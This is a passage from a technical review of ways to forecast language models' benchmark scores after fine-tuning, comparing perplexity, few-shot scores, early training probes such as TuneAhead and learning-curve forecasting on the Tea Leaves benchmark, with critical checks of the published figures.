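The estimate is also well outside the range in which the approximation is reliable. The calculation above assumed that the two models' log-likelihoods differ by much less than 1 after centring. At 0.44 bits per byte, the KL divergence is about 300 nats for a text of average length, so the centred log-likelihoods typically differ by about 24.

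The size of the shift is a poor guide to the change in score, since an 8-bit copy typically moves slightly further than a fine-tune but usually keeps its score. The direction might be more informative, but quantised copies in a family shift in a shared direction. If the regression's weights give that direction a positive or negative value, the formula will predict a similar gain or loss for every quantised copy in the family, whether or not the scores change. A forecaster could check for this by applying the formula to a few quantised copies with known scores, then subtract any common error from its predictions for other copies.

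## Scores after fine-tuning, predicted from the perplexity of the starting model

The methods described so far measure the modified model, so someone has to make it first. A developer choosing between several starting models would rather measure them and fine-tune only the most promising one. The obvious measurement is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other, because starting models with lower perplexity usually scored worse after fine-tuning in one study and usually scored better in the other.

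### Fifty variants of one model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. Thirty-five variants combined seven training objectives with five learning rates (how far each step moves the weights). The objectives included the usual next-token prediction and span corruption, in which the model fills in short hidden passages. Most of the others were mixtures. The other 15 variants changed the training data, for example by leaving out books or keeping only long texts.

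They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: commonsense questions, questions that come with a retrieved document, and questions the model must answer from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, they checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which variant scored higher afterwards. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs wrong.

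| Measurement before fine-tuning | Errors, commonsense | Errors, with document | Errors, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 66.8% | 62.0% | 64.6% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 29.7% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 42.7% | 43.1% | 47.5% |
| Few-shot score, with document | 30.4% | 23.4% | 29.6% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 56.3% | 55.3% | 53.3% |
| Trained classifier | 24.7% | 27.3% | 24.7% |

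Span-corruption perplexity measures how well a model restores hidden tokens, which make up 15% of the text and come in runs of about three. A few-shot score is the accuracy of the model, with its weights unchanged, when the prompt contains a few solved examples (one for commonsense, five for the other tasks). In the version with documents, each example consists of a retrieved document, a question and its answer. The score from this version predicted the fine-tuned commonsense results better than the few-shot commonsense score did.

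For each pair of variants, the classifier receives the two variants' values for each of the five measurements, along with their difference and their product. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 60% of the variants and tested it on pairs from the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. It was right about 90% of the time on the fifth of pairs whose fine-tuned scores differed most, but did little better than guessing on the fifth whose scores were closest.

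These methods all predict which variant is better, not what it will score. The published results allow a rough check of the error in points. On the commonsense questions, the average score was 60.9 with a few-shot prompt and 72.2 after fine-tuning, so predicting no change would have missed by 11.3 points. That is a weak baseline because training on a task's own questions nearly always raises the score. Predicting the average fine-tuned score for every variant misses by only 1.3 points, while adding the average gain to each variant's few-shot score misses by 1.8. On questions with a document, the 50 fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so even a perfect ranking would be of little use.

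### Learning rates and training objectives

Because the error rate was 67%, choosing the variant with the higher perplexity would have been right about two-thirds of the time on commonsense questions. The table of results suggests that learning rate explains this. For each of the seven objectives, the variant with the highest learning rate had a higher perplexity than the one with the lowest, and also scored better on commonsense questions after fine-tuning. A developer who trained the models would know the learning rates without measuring anything, and among pairs that differ only in learning rate, choosing the higher rate would have been right in 62 of 69 cases, excluding ties.

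The training objective has a similar effect. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it favours variants trained only on that task. At the highest learning rate, the variant trained only on next-token prediction had the lowest perplexity of the seven and the worst commonsense score (70.9), while the variant trained only on span corruption had the highest perplexity and the best score (75.4).

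The better measurements may predict well largely because of the same differences in recipe. Span-corruption perplexity perfectly separates the variants that were trained on span corruption from the rest. The few-shot score with documents is above 39 for 13 of the 14 variants with the two highest learning rates and below 38 for all the others. The table also gives these 14 variants' few-shot scores to more decimal places, so a separate evaluation run may have contributed to the gap.

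Perplexity still predicts commonsense scores poorly when only the mixture of data sources varies. Within two groups of six variants that share an objective and a learning rate, the variant with lower perplexity had the better commonsense score in 11 of 29 pairs. Most of these differences are small, and perplexity was measured on text from the Pile. A variant trained without scientific papers and programming forums will predict the Pile less well, whether or not this affects its common sense.

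One variant in the table scores 0.15 on questions answered from memory, while all the others score between 34.9 and 39.1, which looks like a failed run or a typing error. Two pairs of supposedly different variants have identical values in every column, so a random split can put one member of a pair in the classifier's training data and the other in its test data.

### Sixty-one models, each fine-tuned for the test

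Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, partly because some developers have trained their models on material resembling the test. To reduce this disagreement, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same preparation for each benchmark before testing it. They used adapters to fine-tune 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, rose from 0.52 to 0.76.

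They also measured each starting model's perplexity on encyclopaedia articles, forum questions and scientific abstracts, all written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed well with the ranking by score afterwards, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78, or about 89% of pairs in the right order. For instruction-tuned models, which are also common starting points for fine-tuning, the average was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so predictions based on perplexity are too low for these models.

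Some of Zhang and colleagues' choices may have made the rankings more consistent. They dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. They also dropped one whose original ranking conflicted with almost all the others, which they attributed to its unusual prompt. They left the Gemma models out of the perplexity comparison because the software measured their perplexity incorrectly on long texts.

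### A score table close to rank one

After fine-tuning, a single number per model accounted for most of the differences in the table of 61 models and 24 benchmarks. A table has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same row. The invented example below gives scores in points above or below each benchmark's average:

| Model | General level | Reading | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
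| A | −2 | −4 | −8 | −10 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

Each score is the model's general level multiplied by the benchmark's sensitivity, which is 2 for reading, 4 for science and 5 for mathematics. The sensitivities and a model's reading score are enough to calculate its other two scores. The models also come in the same order on all three benchmarks. If B scored +5 in mathematics instead of −5, the table would no longer have rank one, and describing it would require a second number for each model, such as its specific ability in mathematics.

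Real tables are only approximately rank-one. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the rank-one table that best fits the data and measure how much of the variance it explains. It explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% after. Among the Qwen models alone, the share after fine-tuning was 93%.

The remaining 14% can still matter. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical prediction error is 3.7 points, more than twice the 1.6-point standard deviation of the commonsense scores among the 50 variants.

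A model's general level of performance also rises with the computation used in its original training. Among the models with published figures, that computation varies by a factor of more than 5,000, from the smallest Pythia model to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A forecaster could look up the figure instead of measuring perplexity. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much adding perplexity would improve a forecast based on computation alone.

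### Whether the two studies conflict

The 50 variants are the same size and have similar scores, while the base models in the other study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Perplexity could easily distinguish a tiny model from a large one but not two models of the same size.

By a rough calculation, this explains only part of the disagreement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a $\tau$ of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94. With a standard deviation of 10 points among models of mixed sizes, perplexity then acts like a measurement of the final score with an error of about 3.6 points. If the error were the same among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, perplexity would still order about 63% of pairs correctly. Zeng and colleagues found that it ordered 33% correctly for commonsense questions.

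The difference in size can therefore explain a fall from 89% to near 60%, but not to well below 50%. The reversal probably comes from the training recipes. Raising the learning rate or adding span corruption made these variants worse at predicting the next token but better after fine-tuning. The results don't contradict each other, but they give a developer little reason to trust perplexity when choosing between starting models of the same size, especially if their training differed in ways that directly affect next-token prediction.

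### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of perplexity as a predictor would use starting models with the same size, vocabulary, training objective and number of training tokens. The models would differ in one other setting at a time, with several random seeds for each value, and all would get the same fine-tuning data. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether perplexity improves predictions when size is already known. The results should give the prediction errors in points, alongside the errors from predicting the average fine-tuned score for every model of a given size.

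In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether a starting model's perplexity predicts its scores after fine-tuning. They trained groups of models on next-token prediction, varying only weight decay within each group. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. They then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning tasks and compared the weight decay that gave the lowest loss, and therefore the lowest perplexity, before fine-tuning with the one that worked best afterwards.

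| Group of models | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best fine-tuned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest perplexity was not the best after fine-tuning. This error is much milder than the reversal among the 50 variants. The best settings are fairly close together, and a weight decay of 10 could make the loss so much worse that nobody would pick that model. These results are good evidence that perplexity can miss the best of several similar models even when the training objective is the same.

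The amount of fine-tuning also has to be fixed. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. In one group of 13, the checkpoint with the best benchmark score before fine-tuning came third afterwards, and the one in sixth place came first. For most models, scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data. Lines with different slopes can cross. If one model starts at 50 and gains 2 points each time the data doubles, and another starts at 48 and gains 3, they are level after two doublings and the second is ahead after that. A ranking made after light fine-tuning may therefore be wrong for someone with much more data.

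### Equal scores before further training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether models with nearly equal benchmark scores respond similarly to the same further training. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with one billion parameters and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. They then gave every copy the same instruction tuning, after which the copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability.

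Lu and colleagues next trained all the copies on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers, using a common method called direct preference optimisation. This made the copies less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the copy trained on safety text. On one of the three refusal tests, the falls were 51.9 and 35.7 points. A forecast based only on the earlier scores would have been nearly the same for both copies.

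The effect appeared only when the models read the safety text last, and it nearly disappeared when the added text was a tiny fraction of the earlier training. It also appeared in a Pythia model of similar size and with a different training method, reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, which both copies learned equally well. The experiment shows that a few equal scores don't guarantee equal results after further training. However, Lu and colleagues measured the divergence in refusals, so mathematics or coding scores may not diverge in the same way.

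### Measurements on worked answers

Ordinary text may simply be the wrong material for these predictions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, instead test whether a starting model can recognise a good answer before it has learned to write one. Their method, RuDE, works as follows:

1. Take a question with a list of grading criteria, for example a medical question whose answer must state the correct depth for chest compressions.
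2. Have a strong language model write an answer that meets every criterion, and have another check it.
3. Have the first model write a second answer of similar length that breaks one to five chosen criteria and meets the rest.
4. Show both answers to the starting model, labelled A and B, after two solved examples.
5. Count how often it gives the better answer the higher probability.

The questions come from four benchmarks, covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Across 16 starting models with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, the RuDE scores correlated above 0.90 with the benchmark scores of the models' instruction-tuned versions. MMLU accuracy correlated only weakly with the medical scores.

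The correlations may partly reflect model size, as in other collections that mix sizes. Within the Gemma 3 series, for instance, the average RuDE score rises steadily with size, from 45.4% to 61.8%. Developers also used their own data and methods for instruction tuning, so the correlations would be stronger if companies that train good starting models are also good at instruction tuning.

Li and colleagues trained three models with the same method, reinforcement learning on the medical questions. The final ranking matched the RuDE scores, with Qwen2.5-14B first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last. Ranking by size would have reversed the last two, though ranking by release date would have put them in the right order. Three models are too few to show much, since a random ranking would be right one time in six.

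It is also unclear exactly what RuDE measures. Guessing between two answers should give 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4%. In a side experiment with answers of naturally varying quality, one model scored 7.0%. Part of the score may reflect whether the model gives a usable reply, which could itself predict how it responds to instruction tuning.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use worked answers, but need no deliberately flawed ones. They run a model over a solution written by an expert or a stronger model and record how well it predicts each token. One measurement is whether its first choice matches the solution's next token. Others include the rank it gives that token and how uncertain it is. A weighted average then gives some positions more influence:

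$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the measurement at position $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. Suppose a model's first choice is right at the first and third of three tokens, and the weights, which are higher for rarer words, are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The weighted accuracy is $0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5$, compared with 0.67 without weights, because the model missed the rarest word. Ten measurements and eight kinds of weight give 80 such averages.

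Patel and colleagues combined the 80 averages to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. On benchmarks not used to fit the combination, its average rank correlation with actual scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. The best single average, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. The averages were measured on models that had already been through their final training, so the result does not show how well scores can be predicted from a starting model. Many of the ranked models were also used to fit the combination.

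Another experiment by Patel and colleagues is closer to the comparison of equal-sized models, because it used 25 models with one billion parameters, each trained on a different collection of text. They used tiny models trained on the same collections to predict which of two large models would score higher on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and were right for more than 85% of pairs. This suggests that worked answers can reveal differences between models of equal size. However, the large models were tested without any fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same measurements predict which model would gain most from fine-tuning.

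## Fine-tuning results predicted from the first training steps

A developer can forecast the final score of a fine-tuning run from its first few minutes. On one starting model, a method called TuneAhead predicted final MMLU scores this way with a typical error of about 1.5 points. This was far more accurate than the no-change forecast, mainly because the final scores varied widely and many were very low. The advantage could be small among fine-tunes that all went well.

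### A probe of 100 steps

Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, call the short training run a probe. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Compute 14 numbers that describe the dataset, such as its size, the average length of its examples, the share of near-duplicates and the starting model's perplexity on it.
2. Fine-tune the starting model on the dataset for 100 steps, using the settings planned for the full run.
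3. Record the loss and the gradient at every step, and condense these records into ten more numbers. The gradient lists, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight.
4. Do the same for many other fine-tuning runs, finish those runs and measure their benchmark scores.
5. Fit boosted decision trees, the kind of predictor that Unterthiner and colleagues used on image networks, to the 24 numbers and the final scores.

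For a new dataset, the developer carries out only the first three steps and passes the 24 numbers to the trees.

Three of the ten probe measurements concern the loss. One is simply its initial value. Another is the speed at which it falls, for which the program fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss $L_t$ at step $t$:

$$\ln L_t \approx a + bt$$

If the loss falls smoothly from 2.0 to 1.6 in 100 steps, the slope $b$ is about −0.0022. The third is the variance of the loss over the probe.

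Others concern the gradient. Gradient consistency is the average cosine similarity between the gradients $g_t$ and $g_{t+1}$ of successive steps:

$$c_t = \frac{g_t \cdot g_{t+1}}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_{t+1} \rVert}$$

In a model with only two weights, successive gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, so both steps push the model in nearly the same direction. Gradients of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0, which may mean that the model is learning unrelated things from different batches of data. The program also measures how far the weights have moved, how much adding small random noise to them raises the loss, and how much accuracy the model has lost on an unrelated task.

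Luo and colleagues started with more than 50 candidate measurements and removed those that contributed little, duplicated others or had an inconsistent effect on the forecast. They made this selection without using the test runs. The final 24 measurements do not include the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples per step), so these two settings influence the forecast only through their effect on the probe.

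The probe takes about eight minutes, or 4.3% of the time for a full run. The dataset descriptors add another 0.2%.

### Errors on MMLU and TruthfulQA

Luo and colleagues built their datasets from public collections of instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. They took samples of 500 to 25,000 examples, restricted some to particular subjects and assigned wrong labels to up to 20% of the examples. They then trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in more than 1,300 runs, averaged each final score over three random seeds and held out 370 runs for testing.

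The table gives the root-mean-square error in points and the share of forecasts within 3 points of the actual score.

| Forecast based on | MMLU: error | MMLU: within 3 points | TruthfulQA: error | TruthfulQA: within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of the probe's validation loss | 7.43 | 32.8% | 7.10 | 38.4% |
| Starting model's perplexity on the dataset | 6.58 | 32.8% | 6.33 | 37.0% |
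| 14 dataset descriptors | 3.50 | 49.3% | 3.90 | 48.6% |
| 10 probe measurements | 3.38 | 55.6% | 3.60 | 52.3% |
| Slope of the probe's loss | 3.33 | 67.5% | 3.45 | 62.5% |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 85.8% | 2.54 | 70.6% |
| TuneAhead, all 24 measurements | 1.47 | 95.1% | 2.17 | 74.8% |

The strongest competitor is ProxyLM, an earlier method that predicts a large model's score from the scores of much smaller models, which here have 135 to 560 million parameters.

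The dataset descriptors and the probe complement each other. Forecasts from either one alone have an error of about 3.4 or 3.5 points on MMLU. Averaging two forecasts with unrelated errors of that size would give an error of about 2.4 points, so the trees must also benefit from combining the measurements in other ways. For instance, a fast fall in the loss may be a good sign on a varied dataset but a sign of memorisation on one full of duplicates.

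Most of the probe's value may come from one measurement, the slope of the loss. It predicted slightly better alone than all ten probe measurements together, even though a slope is one of the ten. Support vector regression, another standard method, had almost exactly the same error as the trees, so the choice of predictor matters less.

Doubling the probe from 100 to 200 steps barely improved the forecasts. The share of MMLU forecasts within 2 points of the actual score rose from 82.5% to 82.8%, while the probe took about 12 minutes instead of 8.

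The TruthfulQA results show that the method isn't limited to MMLU, but they aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same fine-tuned models and a run that ruins a model will usually lower its scores on both benchmarks. On a separate set of 450 models fine-tuned to summarise conversations, TuneAhead was only slightly more accurate than ProxyLM, with an error of 2.67 points compared with 2.74 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

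Luo and colleagues' test set has 370 runs, but the percentages they report for each learning rate and batch size correspond to 268 runs in total, as do their overall MMLU percentages. Some test runs may therefore be missing from the published results.

### Ruined fine-tunes and the no-change forecast

Luo and colleagues don't report the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before fine-tuning, but the root-mean-square error of the no-change forecast must be at least about 17 points. All the runs started from the same model, so this forecast is the same number for every run, and its error can't be below the standard deviation of the actual scores. The published errors and $R^2$ values imply that standard deviation. For example, the extrapolation of the validation loss has an error of 7.43 and an $R^2$ of 0.81, which gives $7.43 / \sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 17$.

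TuneAhead's skill against the no-change forecast, calculated with root-mean-square errors, is therefore at least $1 - 1.47/17 \approx 0.91$. This is an excellent result for this collection of models, but it depends heavily on the 17-point spread, which is very large for fine-tunes of one model.

Many of the runs evidently did serious damage to the model. About 56% of the test runs scored below 50% on MMLU, while 2.9% scored above 70%, so the starting model was capable of much better results. One run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The wrong labels and the learning rates may each explain part of the damage. Luo and colleagues list learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00003 when they describe the experiments, but 0.0002 and 0.0003 when they break down the results. Rates ten times higher would be much more likely to damage a model.

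Predicting damage lets a developer cancel a bad run early. Luo and colleagues simulated a developer who completes a run only if its predicted score exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 55%, the developer would complete 36.1% of the runs and save 58.4% of the computation, after accounting for the probes' own use. The completed runs would include 94.5% of those that actually scored above 55%, and almost none that scored below.

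The same simulation gives a much worse result near the top of the range. With a threshold of 70%, the developer would complete 8.8% of the runs. Only about 2.4% of all runs would be completed and score above 70%, so around seven in ten of the completed runs would fall short. About 16% of the test runs scored between 65% and 70%. If those scores are spread evenly, their standard deviation is 1.4 points, about the same as TuneAhead's overall error. Unless its error is smaller in that range, guessing 67.5% for each run would have been about as accurate.

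That range is probably closer to the situation of a developer with clean data and sensible settings, who wants to know which of several successful fine-tunes will be best or whether a fine-tune will lower the score by one point or three. Testing the predictions in that range would require their errors on runs that ended near the starting model's score, and the error of the no-change forecast on the same runs.

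The savings also exclude the compute needed to train the predictor, including the roughly 950 runs outside the test set. If screening saves 58.4% of the compute for each new run, a developer would have to screen about 1,600 more runs to make up for those 950, even with one seed per run instead of three.

The method might also help to repair a run. In one example, it predicted a score of 21.2% for the run that scored 20.2%. According to an analysis of the decision trees, the forecast was low because of an unstable loss, many duplicates and many unusual examples. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser and removed duplicates and unusual examples, which raised the score to 48.7%. Since they made all these changes together, it is unclear which of them helped.

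### What one starting model and a random split leave untested

The main predictor applies only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Luo and colleagues also collected 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 450 on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, and trained a new predictor for each model. The errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points, compared with 6.76 and 4.00 for ProxyLM. They attribute the larger errors, relative to the main predictor, to having fewer runs. These results show that the procedure works on other models, but not that a predictor trained on one model works on another. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that a very different starting model may need its own calibration runs.

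They assigned the runs to training and test data at random. Every run starts from the same model, so there are no model families to hold out, but the datasets do fall into families. A run on a sample of Alpaca with 10% wrong labels could be in the training data and a run on one with 12% in the test data. The predictor then only has to interpolate between similar datasets. A stricter test would hold out every run on data made from Alpaca, or use datasets from a field, such as medicine, that the training runs do not cover.

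The experiments also used only adapters and a narrow range of settings. Updating all the weights, or training an adapter on a quantised model, could change how the probe's measurements relate to the final score.

### Error that a longer probe can remove and error that it can't

Three of TuneAhead's developers examined the limits of such forecasts in a companion paper. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

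$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{intrinsic limit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{optimisation variance}}$$

Here $R$ is the final score, $I_c$ is everything the forecaster knows after a probe of $c$ steps, and $I_\infty$ is everything they would know after watching the whole run. The intrinsic limit is the uncertainty that would remain even then. The optimisation variance is the extra uncertainty from seeing only the first $c$ steps, and a longer probe can reduce it.

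Suppose a fine-tuning run is equally likely to end near a score of 40 or 60, depending on the order of the training examples, and the measured score varies around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points. Before training, the best forecast is 50, with an expected squared error of 100 + 4 = 104, or a typical error of 10.2 points. After 100 steps, the forecaster can tell with 90% confidence which score the run will end near. The best forecast is then 42 or 58, with an expected squared error of 36 + 4 = 40, or a typical error of 6.3 points. Observing more steps doesn't reduce the variance of 4 in the measured score, so the typical error can't fall below 2 points.

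Under certain assumptions about the later stages of training, the optimisation variance can't shrink faster than $Kc^{-\alpha}$ as the probe gets longer. The constants $K$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task and on the training method, and a small $\alpha$ means that the uncertainty shrinks slowly. If it follows this curve exactly, and each additional step costs the equivalent of $\kappa$ units of squared error, the best length for the probe is

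$$c^\star = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(\alpha + 1)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $K = 400$ and $\kappa = 0.04$, the best length is 100 steps. Doubling it to 200 would reduce the expected squared error from 4 to 2, but the extra 100 steps would add a penalty of 4.

The paper sorts fine-tuning tasks into three types:

| Type of task | Intrinsic limit | Effect of a longer probe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
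| Static-sufficient | Usually low | Almost none, because the outcome is clear from the start | Classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) |
| Dynamic-critical | Low | Large, because the outcome becomes clear only slowly | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) |
| Noise-dominant | High | Little, because most of the uncertainty is permanent | Data with many wrong or ambiguous labels |

In a noise-dominant task with an intrinsic limit of 100 and an optimisation variance of 20, even an infinitely long probe would only reduce the typical error from 11 to 10 points. On a dynamic-critical task, stopping the probe too early can make the forecast unstable. TuneAhead was not tested on GSM8K, so its 100-step probe is unproven on the kind of benchmark for which this theory recommends a longer probe.

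The formula for dividing the error is mathematically sound, but Luo and colleagues' interpretation of its parts is debatable. A complete record of a training run includes the final weights, which determine the score apart from any randomness in the test. The intrinsic limit should therefore be small even for a dataset full of wrong labels, as long as the harm they do is visible during training. Luo and colleagues instead treat poor labels and a mismatch between model and data as causes of a high intrinsic limit.

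Their experiments support the theory only indirectly. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on tasks that included SST-2, GSM8K and MMLU, with 1,500 runs for each task and probe length. They measured how much the results varied between runs, which they distinguish from forecast error. Before fitting the curves, they adjusted the measurements so that the variation could never rise as the probe got longer. They assigned each task to one of the three types using the fitted values of $\alpha$ and the intrinsic limit, so it is unsurprising that the types occupy different areas of a chart of those two values.

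The most practical finding is that 100 steps are usually enough to classify a task. After 25 steps, 69% of tasks had the same type as in the full analysis, and after 100 steps, 90% did. With 200 steps, the probe took 71% longer and the share was still 90%.

### Forecasting the rest of a training curve

A forecaster can also predict how training will continue. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tea Leaves, a benchmark built from 682 real training runs. Each forecaster gets the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest of its curve. The curve usually shows the loss or, in reinforcement learning, the reward the model earns for its answers, but it doesn't show a benchmark score.

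A falling training loss doesn't guarantee a higher benchmark score, because a model can learn to reproduce poor answers accurately and do worse on MMLU as a result. In the TuneAhead experiments, extrapolating the validation loss was the least accurate way to forecast MMLU. That method used a straight line, so a better loss forecast might have helped, but someone would still have to convert the loss into a score.

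Zhao and colleagues compared 11 large language models with eight other methods. Most forecasters received the beginning of the curve as ten averages, each covering 2% of the planned run. The language models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code. Every forecaster predicted eight later points. Zhao and colleagues finalized the selection of 450 test runs before evaluating any forecaster. The other 232 test runs are community uploads, chosen by a rule that they fixed before running any model on the uploads.

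They measure accuracy with a skill score whose reference is the last observed value. This resembles the no-change forecast, but it starts from a point within the same run instead of the starting model's benchmark score. If $\rho_i$ is a method's error on run $i$ divided by the error of repeating the last value, the skill over $n$ runs of one kind is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \rho_i\right)$$

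For two runs with ratios of 0.25 and 1, this gives a skill of 0.5. An ordinary average of the ratios would give a skill of 0.375, so the formula gives extra weight to runs that a method predicts very well.

| Type of run | Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training (loss) | 150 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 150 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Both types of loss curve together | 300 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
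| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 150 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community uploads (mixed) | 232 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best curve fitter for losses, LC-PFN, is a neural network designed to continue learning curves, and it uses only the curve's values. Loss curves are usually smooth, so the first fifth contains most of the information, and the settings and code add little. The language models have a clearer advantage when given less of the curve. With only the first 10%, the two strongest reached a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 on a subset of the runs, compared with 0.18 for LC-PFN.

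Reward curves are much noisier than loss curves, and repeating the last value is hard to beat. Claude Opus 5 had the highest skill, 0.43. The description and the code helped here, since its skill was 0.33 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best result on fine-tuning losses, but its skill in reinforcement learning was −0.15, worse than repeating the last value.

### Sparse logs and failing runs

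The community runs come from 184 people who uploaded their training records to Hugging Face, so they are closest to the typical modified model. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 on these runs. NCPL, a predictor trained on the settings and curves of past runs, had a skill of −0.17.

The main reason is that the community runs logged few measurements, about seven in each 2% of a run compared with about 59 in the larger projects. An average of seven noisy values has a standard error about 2.9 times that of an average of 59, so the direction of the curve is harder to see. Separately, scatter in the later points adds error to every forecast, however good, which brings the skill closer to zero.

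Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by thinning the dense logs to the density of the community logs, with comparable noise. They then fitted the best smooth curve using data from the whole run. The curve's error rose by 95% of the difference between the two groups of runs. Adding or removing descriptive details hardly changed the errors, so missing descriptions didn't explain the difference. Logging more often takes almost no extra resources and would probably improve later forecasts more than switching to a stronger language model.

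Failing runs are even harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues studied 100 runs that failed and 200 similar runs that stayed healthy. The strongest language models rated the failing run as riskier in 73% of comparisons with a healthy run when the failure was 2% of the planned run length away. When the failure was 10% away, they did so in 61% to 67% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%.

A practical monitor also has to avoid too many false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method, boosted trees on simple statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures. The language models caught at most 36%. One rule did better, but only because it used the same KL divergence that had defined 38 of the 100 failures.

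These results are compatible with TuneAhead's success with damaged models because the tasks are different. A run in the TuneAhead collection can finish normally and still produce a model with a poor MMLU score, often because of flaws in the dataset that the descriptors measure directly. TuneAhead's predictor had also learned from hundreds of similar runs. The monitors in Tea Leaves had to predict a breakdown during training, mostly from a single logged quantity, in runs from many different projects. Recording gradients, as TuneAhead does, might give an earlier warning.

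### What related runs add

Examples of similar runs improved the forecasts. For 125 of the test questions, Zhao and colleagues searched a database for the three past runs with the most similar settings and showed GPT-5.6 Sol their complete curves. They excluded runs from the same sweep (a set of runs in which a developer systematically varies a few settings). The error fell by 39% when the database held 1,726 runs and by 10%, which could be chance, when it held 17. The larger database helped because it was more likely to contain a close match.

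The benefit comes mainly from the curves, not from the language model's reasoning about them. The curve fitter FT-PFN, given the same three related runs, reached a skill of 0.82, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.80. Letting language models run code and search the literature cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed their skill by at most 0.11.

NCPL's skill was 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep, and 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues removed those runs. TuneAhead was tested on a random split, so its skill might also drop if related runs were removed from its training data. The size of that drop can't be inferred from NCPL, which is a different method and predicts a different quantity.

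### Stopping the weaker runs early

A forecast made after 20% of a run is most useful for deciding which runs to finish. If a developer starts $n$ runs, watches the first 20% of each and completes the best $m$, the total cost as a share of running everything is

$$0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{m}{n}$$

Completing one run out of ten takes 28% of the compute needed to complete all ten. The obvious alternative to forecasting is to complete the runs that are currently ahead.

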